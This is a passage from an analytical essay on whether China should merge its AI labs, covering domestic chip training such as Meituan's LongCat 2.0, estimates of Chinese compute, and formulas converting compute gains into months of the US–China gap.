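Defenders of the chip policy usually argue that China is accepting slower progress now in exchange for a chip supply that the United States can't cut off. Huawei can't find every fault in its chips and software until demanding customers use them for large training runs. If the labs could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, few would spend months on that work. DeepSeek's failed run may therefore have helped the next company that tried Huawei's chips. Ritwik Gupta, who studies AI at Berkeley, told Olcott and Wu in 2025 that Huawei was having "growing pains" and that leading models trained on its chips were a matter of time.

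Meituan, a food-delivery company, provided the best test of this less than a year later. On 30 June 2026 it released LongCat 2.0, a model that has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) compares its size and the length of text it can handle with those of DeepSeek's latest flagship. Meituan trained the model from scratch on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips and made it free for commercial use a week after its release (*China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips*, China Economic Review, 2026).

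Meituan's description of the model, *LongCat-2.0*, refers only to "AI ASIC superpods" and doesn't name the chipmaker. The chips were probably Huawei's, because Meituan's launch announcement mentions fixing errors in HCCL, the software that Huawei's chips use to communicate with each other.

According to the announcement, as reported by Yang (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, Meituan had to solve three problems:

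- Chips and connections kept failing. Meituan wrote software that recovered from faults automatically and let the cluster grow or shrink during training, which cut the daily failure rate by more than 70 percent.
- Small numerical errors could spoil the model without stopping the run. Meituan wrote its own versions of some basic operations so that the same input always gave exactly the same output, and then compared results bit by bit.
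- The chips spent too much time waiting. Better scheduling and use of memory raised the share of their theoretical speed that they actually delivered.

The cluster eventually processed more than a trillion tokens a day. According to the model card, the whole run covered more than 35 trillion tokens, and Meituan never had to return to an earlier version of the model. DeepSeek had reportedly been unable to solve the kinds of problems that force a lab to do that.

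By a rough calculation, each Chinese chip in Meituan's cluster did about a fifth as much work a day as an Nvidia H800. The work in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the parameters used for each one. By that measure, the cluster did almost five times as much work a day as the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3, or as much as about 10,000 H800s, but it had 24 times as many chips. The real difference may be smaller, because Meituan gives only a minimum speed, some of its chips may have been spares, and DeepSeek saved time by using less precise arithmetic. Even so, a country that trains its models this way needs far more chips and electricity to get the same result.

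The model seems to be good. Meituan reported a score of 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But developers can choose which test results to publish. LongCat also did not stay among the leaders for long. By late October, DeepSeek and Z.ai shared the highest score on Artificial Analysis' index among models with downloadable weights.

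Very large models had been trained on Chinese chips before LongCat. By December 2025 the state-owned phone company China Telecom had trained models on Huawei hardware, the largest with more than a trillion parameters, according to *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025). Smaller teams can now use Huawei's chips for simpler jobs. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training DeepSeek's V4 Flash on 128 of them for 800 steps without a numerical failure, though training such a model from scratch is a far larger job.

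So the defence is right that Chinese chips can train a large and capable model, and DeepSeek's trouble in 2025 did not show otherwise. LongCat is weaker evidence that Beijing's pressure was responsible. Wang (2026) reports in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练* that Meituan had been adapting its software to Chinese chips since 2023, and mentions limited access to advanced foreign chips as the background. That work began two years before officials reportedly approached DeepSeek. American export controls had already given Chinese companies a reason to start, and Beijing's later limits on Nvidia purchases may have added only a little.

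Meituan's three years of preparation also suggest a less disruptive way to build a domestic chip supply. One or two companies with other sources of income can work out how to train on Chinese chips while the strongest labs keep using Nvidia's. Once the software is reliable, the others can switch. If officials press the best lab to go first, as they seem to have done with DeepSeek, a failed run can slow the whole country's progress.

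As with a merger, whether the policy helps China depends on how soon AGI arrives. Over ten years, a secure supply of chips could easily make up for a few months lost in 2025 and 2026, but if AGI is two years away, Huawei and SMIC may not be making enough chips in time to do so.

### What a state lab would gain from official favour

A merged lab would get some privileges. Huawei decided in 2026 to give DeepSeek fewer of its newest chips than it gave the big internet companies, whereas a national lab could expect to get them first. It could also get import licences more easily. If Beijing had given one lab all of the roughly 200,000 H200 chips it was considering in July, that lab would have had 20 times as many as any of the internet companies reportedly received. The state could also find the lab a site, connect it to a power station and approve its models without delay. These advantages would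 help most with very large training runs.

But the same officials would expect more in return. DeepSeek reportedly came under pressure to use Huawei's chips, but as a private company with its own money, it could go back to Nvidia when the attempt failed. The director of a state lab might have to keep trying, because giving up would embarrass Huawei and the officials who had promised that Chinese chips were ready. A state lab might get priority for Chinese chips, but it would find it harder to rent the Nvidia chips its researchers would prefer from data centers abroad, since Washington could easily single it out for sanctions.

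Having separate companies limits the damage from official pressure, because officials have not put the same pressure on all of them. While DeepSeek was adapting its software, Moonshot and Alibaba could continue their own work. If the labs had been merged, a failed training run would have delayed the whole country's next model.

The government might drop its other aims if it became convinced that AGI was close. It could then let the chips in Hong Kong through, relax the travel rules and tell the merged lab to use whatever hardware worked best. Supporters of a merger usually assume the government would think this way. But it could do the same for the existing companies, which would bring most of the benefit without a merger.

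## What a merger would do to estimates of the US–China gap

How much a merger would narrow the gap depends first on how many chips China has available to pool, and the leading estimates differ almost threefold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, or about 1 million of some 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Google alone owned about five times as much, and the Chinese share had been falling.

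### How much compute there is to pool

Epoch AI counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland Chinese customers have bought. It leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 percent of the world total. About 460,000 were bought legally from foreign chipmakers, 450,000 were smuggled and 900,000 came from Chinese chipmakers. The remaining million or so, the least certain part of the estimate, were rented abroad. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

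A companion article from ChinaTalk worked backwards from what China's chatbots, recommendation systems and training runs need, and also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It found that the known work needs only about 558,000, then assumed that a fifth of China's chips are busy at any moment. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the total would be 1.9 million if 30 percent were busy and 5.6 million if 10 percent were. The article also estimates that only about 128,000 H100-equivalents are in dedicated training clusters.

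*AI 2027* assumes that the state would pool two-thirds of China's compute. The table compares that amount with what individual American labs had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Estimate of China's compute | Total (H100-equivalents) | Two-thirds of it | Nearest American lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.0 million | 0.7 million | xAI (0.6–0.7 million) |
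| ChinaTalk, without rented chips | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | Anthropic (1 million or more) |
| ChinaTalk, with rented chips | 2.8 million | 1.9 million | OpenAI (1.7 million) |

A pooled Chinese project would have been the size of one large American lab. Google DeepMind may have had more chips than OpenAI, but Epoch AI can't tell how Google divides them.

These comparisons probably make China look stronger than it is. H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical peak speed, which Huawei's chips often fail to reach in practice, and Huawei is now the largest source of Chinese compute. The American labs have also grown since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. China's pool would have had to grow about as fast to keep its place, but hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips were held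 in Hong Kong that year pending Beijing's approval.

### How many months China is behind

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In October, Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

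Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its first place in a test of building web pages and app screens. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the newest American models at cyberattacks. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Even a gap that small would be about four months on Epoch AI's index, where GPT-5.2 scores about 152 and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024.

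Measuring the gap in months can also mislead. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. But they trailed by 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year. The frontier seems to have been moving faster than usual, so the same difference in ability amounted to fewer months.

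Labs also release models at irregular intervals. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that the gap looks too long or too short depending on whether you measure from the American model just above the Chinese one or the one just below, so scaling01 prefers to compare smooth curves. All of these measurements also depend on models that outsiders can test. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed scores for three unreleased models, the latest of which is far ahead of its best public model. Unless Chinese labs are holding back equally strong models, the true gap is longer than the public one. Seven months is a reasonable working estimate of the gap.

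### Converting compute into months

The following is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a merger multiplies the compute of China's leading project by k, and the frontier's effective compute (physical compute times the efficiency of methods) grows g-fold a year. After t years the frontier has grown by a factor of gᵗ. The merger is therefore worth the time it takes the frontier to grow by a factor of k:

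gain in months = 12 × ln k ÷ ln g

A reasonable middle value for hardware growth is 3.3-fold a year, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold annual gain from better methods in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Epoch AI, their approach uses data on training compute to work out how much of the improvement in models came from bigger runs and how much from better software. Multiplying the two rates gives g of about 20.

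Tripling the leading project's compute then gains 12 × 1.10 ÷ 2.99, or about 4.4 months. That would cut a seven-month gap to less than three months. A tenfold increase would gain about nine months, enough to put China slightly ahead if nothing else changed.

The formula roughly matches the present gap. It predicts that a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods will trail by about nine months. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. If anything, the formula gives compute a little too much weight.

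An estimate of the gap that left out methods would give compute far too much weight. Based only on hardware growth of 3.3-fold a year, a tripling of compute would count as 11 months of progress. But a lab with the compute the leader had 11 months ago is less than 11 months behind, because it can use today's methods.

k depends on which lab China starts from. ByteDance already has a large share of the country's chips, so merging the others into it might not triple its compute. Moonshot has the best models but far fewer chips, so its compute could grow by a much larger factor. Either way, the project would be limited by the compute available to pool. If Epoch AI's count is right, a project with two-thirds of China's compute would have had 40 percent as much as OpenAI at the end of 2025. With equally good methods, it would have been almost four months behind.

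### When slower research cancels the gain

Now suppose the merged lab improves its methods more slowly. A slowdown of a quarter means that it needs a year to make the progress that separate labs would have made in nine months. Its methods improve 3.8-fold a year instead of sixfold, and so fall behind by a factor of about 1.6 every year. If a is the normal yearly improvement in methods and s is the slowdown as a fraction, the loss cancels the gain after:

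years to break even = ln k ÷ (s × ln a)

Hardware growth drops out because new chips arrive at the same rate either way.

| Rise in the leading project's compute | Immediate gain | Cancelled after, if methods slow by a quarter | Cancelled after, if methods slow by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.8 months | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 3 times | 4.4 months | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 5 times | 6.5 months | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
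| 10 times | 9 months | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |

After the break-even date, China would be further behind than if it had left the labs alone.

A merger looks worse the faster methods normally improve, because the time gained from extra compute is smaller and is cancelled sooner. If methods normally improve tenfold a year, tripling the compute gains 3.8 months, and slowing progress in methods by a quarter cancels that gain in 1.9 years. If they normally improve threefold a year, the gain is 5.7 months and takes four years to cancel.

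Nobody has measured s, and it could be negative. Ending duplicated experiments would free some compute, but moving chips from other uses could speed up research much more. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that cutting a lab's compute tenfold slows its research by a factor of 2.5. By the same rule, tripling the chips per researcher would speed up research by about half, enough to offset a manager who slowed everything down by a third. This gain would come only from chips that weren't already used for AI research, because a merger pools the labs' researchers along with their chips.

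The break-even formula also overstates how far a merged lab would fall behind over long periods. It assumes the lab's methods would keep losing ground indefinitely, but a real lab could copy published American methods or train on American models' outputs. A merged lab with poor ideas of its own might therefore stay about a year behind, much as a weak start-up does now. The formula is most useful for the first two or three years.

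It also treats compute and methods as independent, which is not quite true. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help more in larger training runs. In an example with made-up numbers, the mixture-of-experts design multiplies the efficiency of a small run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by 4. If the benefit grew steadily between those two sizes, tripling the size of a run would add another 13 percent to the design's efficiency, worth about half a month. This effect favours merging, but only slightly.

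### The cost of the transition

The calculations so far assume that the merged lab starts working at once. If methods stopped improving for about seven months while new chips kept arriving, the delay would cancel the 4.4-month gain from tripling compute. A full year of improvement at half the normal speed would leave less than one month of that gain. For comparison, Google took almost eight months after its merger to release the first Gemini models. Its researchers kept working during that time, but Google had only two labs and one family of chips to combine.

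The state could reduce the cost by merging in stages, as in *AI 2027*, but then the extra compute also arrives later.

### What recent evidence does to the numbers

Several findings from late 2026 suggest that extra compute is worth fewer months than in the illustration. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, who can see figures that outsiders can't, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. If algorithms are improving more than sixfold a year, the gain from a merger is smaller and runs out sooner.

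Anthropic also disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This weakens the argument that China needs a merger to gather enough chips for a frontier training run. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.7 million hours of H800 chip time. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 80 million chip-hours, or nearly 40,000 H800s for three months. Several Chinese companies could probably manage that alone, and Meituan has already kept 50,000 weaker Chinese chips working on one model.

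But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if labs use most of their compute to find better methods and much less for the final training run. In that case, a merger would help mainly by giving researchers more chips for experiments, which would happen only if the state took chips from other uses.

The frontier may also be speeding up. In November OpenAI published how well 13 of its models predicted a fixed set of its own code after their first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The result covers one company and one dataset, and bigger training runs could explain some of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that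 Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as a year ago, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The reasons for this estimate are hard for others to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative.

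If effective compute at the frontier is now growing 20-fold every six months, tripling China's compute would gain it only 2.2 months. A larger danger for China is that its labs might not speed up as much as American ones. If the Americans made two years' worth of progress each year and the Chinese made one, the gap would widen by about six months a year, more than China would gain from the tripling.

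### If AI systems choose the experiments

The case against merging relies on human judgement, since separate teams try ideas that a single leadership would reject. This argument weakens if AI systems come to design the experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how close they are to doing so. It has eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same in every test, writes the code and runs it. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

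If the expert needs 20 chip-hours to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Supporters of a merger could argue that once AI does most of the experimental design, a country could merge its human teams and lose little, and research would depend more on how many chips the AI could use. They could also argue that a quick gain would then be worth more, because a better model would design better experiments for its successor.

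However, China would have to supply the AI as well as the chips. If the three-month doubling holds, an AI researcher seven months behind the frontier gets only about a fifth as much out of each chip-hour. Tripling the chips would not make up for that. So automated research could make the present gap harder to close, whether or not the labs merge. (Chinese labs may be able to use American models for some of this work, but only for as long as American companies let them or fail to stop them.)

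*TasteVal* also tests only part of what a research programme does. The problems are fixed in advance, so the models don't have to decide what is worth working on, which is where DeepSeek's young researcher made his contribution. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half or more. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. An AI reviewer checked 540 of the models' official submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for real inventions. For now, these results suggest that AI can replace much of the tuning and recombining that research teams do, but they provide little evidence about the rare new ideas that opponents of a merger want to protect.

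Better AI researchers also affect the time available. Putting the paper's result into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, though the paper calls this a naive extrapolation. In the illustration, a merger at the end of 2026 that tripled compute and slowed methods by a quarter would still be helping China in late 2028 but would be hurting it by mid-2030. If the merger slowed methods by half, it would be hurting China by both dates.

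### Secrecy and open releases

A merged lab would probably publish less. s already includes most of the resulting harm to Chinese research, because losing open models and outside corrections slows the improvement of methods. Keeping Chinese methods from American labs would offset some of that harm only if American labs need those methods.

Secrecy would also make the gap harder to measure. CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro because anyone could download it. If the merged lab released nothing, the gap measured from public models would grow every month even if the lab were catching up. American officials might then underestimate China, or they might realize the figures were unreliable and assume the worst.

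### How the United States might respond

The most drastic response would be for the United States to merge its own labs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as OpenAI alone. By the same formula, merging them would have gained the United States almost three months. Adding the frontier labs at Google and Meta, which Epoch AI guesses used about 15 percent of the world's compute, would have raised the gain to about five months, slightly more than China gets from a tripling. Both countries would then have a merged lab and the slower research that may come with it, and the gap would be about the same as before the mergers.

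The United States may not need a merger to concentrate its compute, because the market is already concentrating some of it. A Chinese merger would have to keep pace with this. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two labs had 20 percent of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, their share would reach about 40 percent in two and a half years.

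Washington could also cut off the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk calls for requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, which would make such a ban much easier to enforce. By its count, rented chips are more than a third of China's compute, so losing them would set a pooled project back almost two months.

The two governments might instead agree to slow down. *AI 2040*, a new scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo's group, recommends a deal with China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, discussed it with Lawfare in August 2026. Such a deal would remove much of the reason for a merger. Even if a merged lab improved its methods only a tenth more slowly than separate labs, it would lose the benefit of tripled compute in about six years, which is shorter than the ten-year delay.
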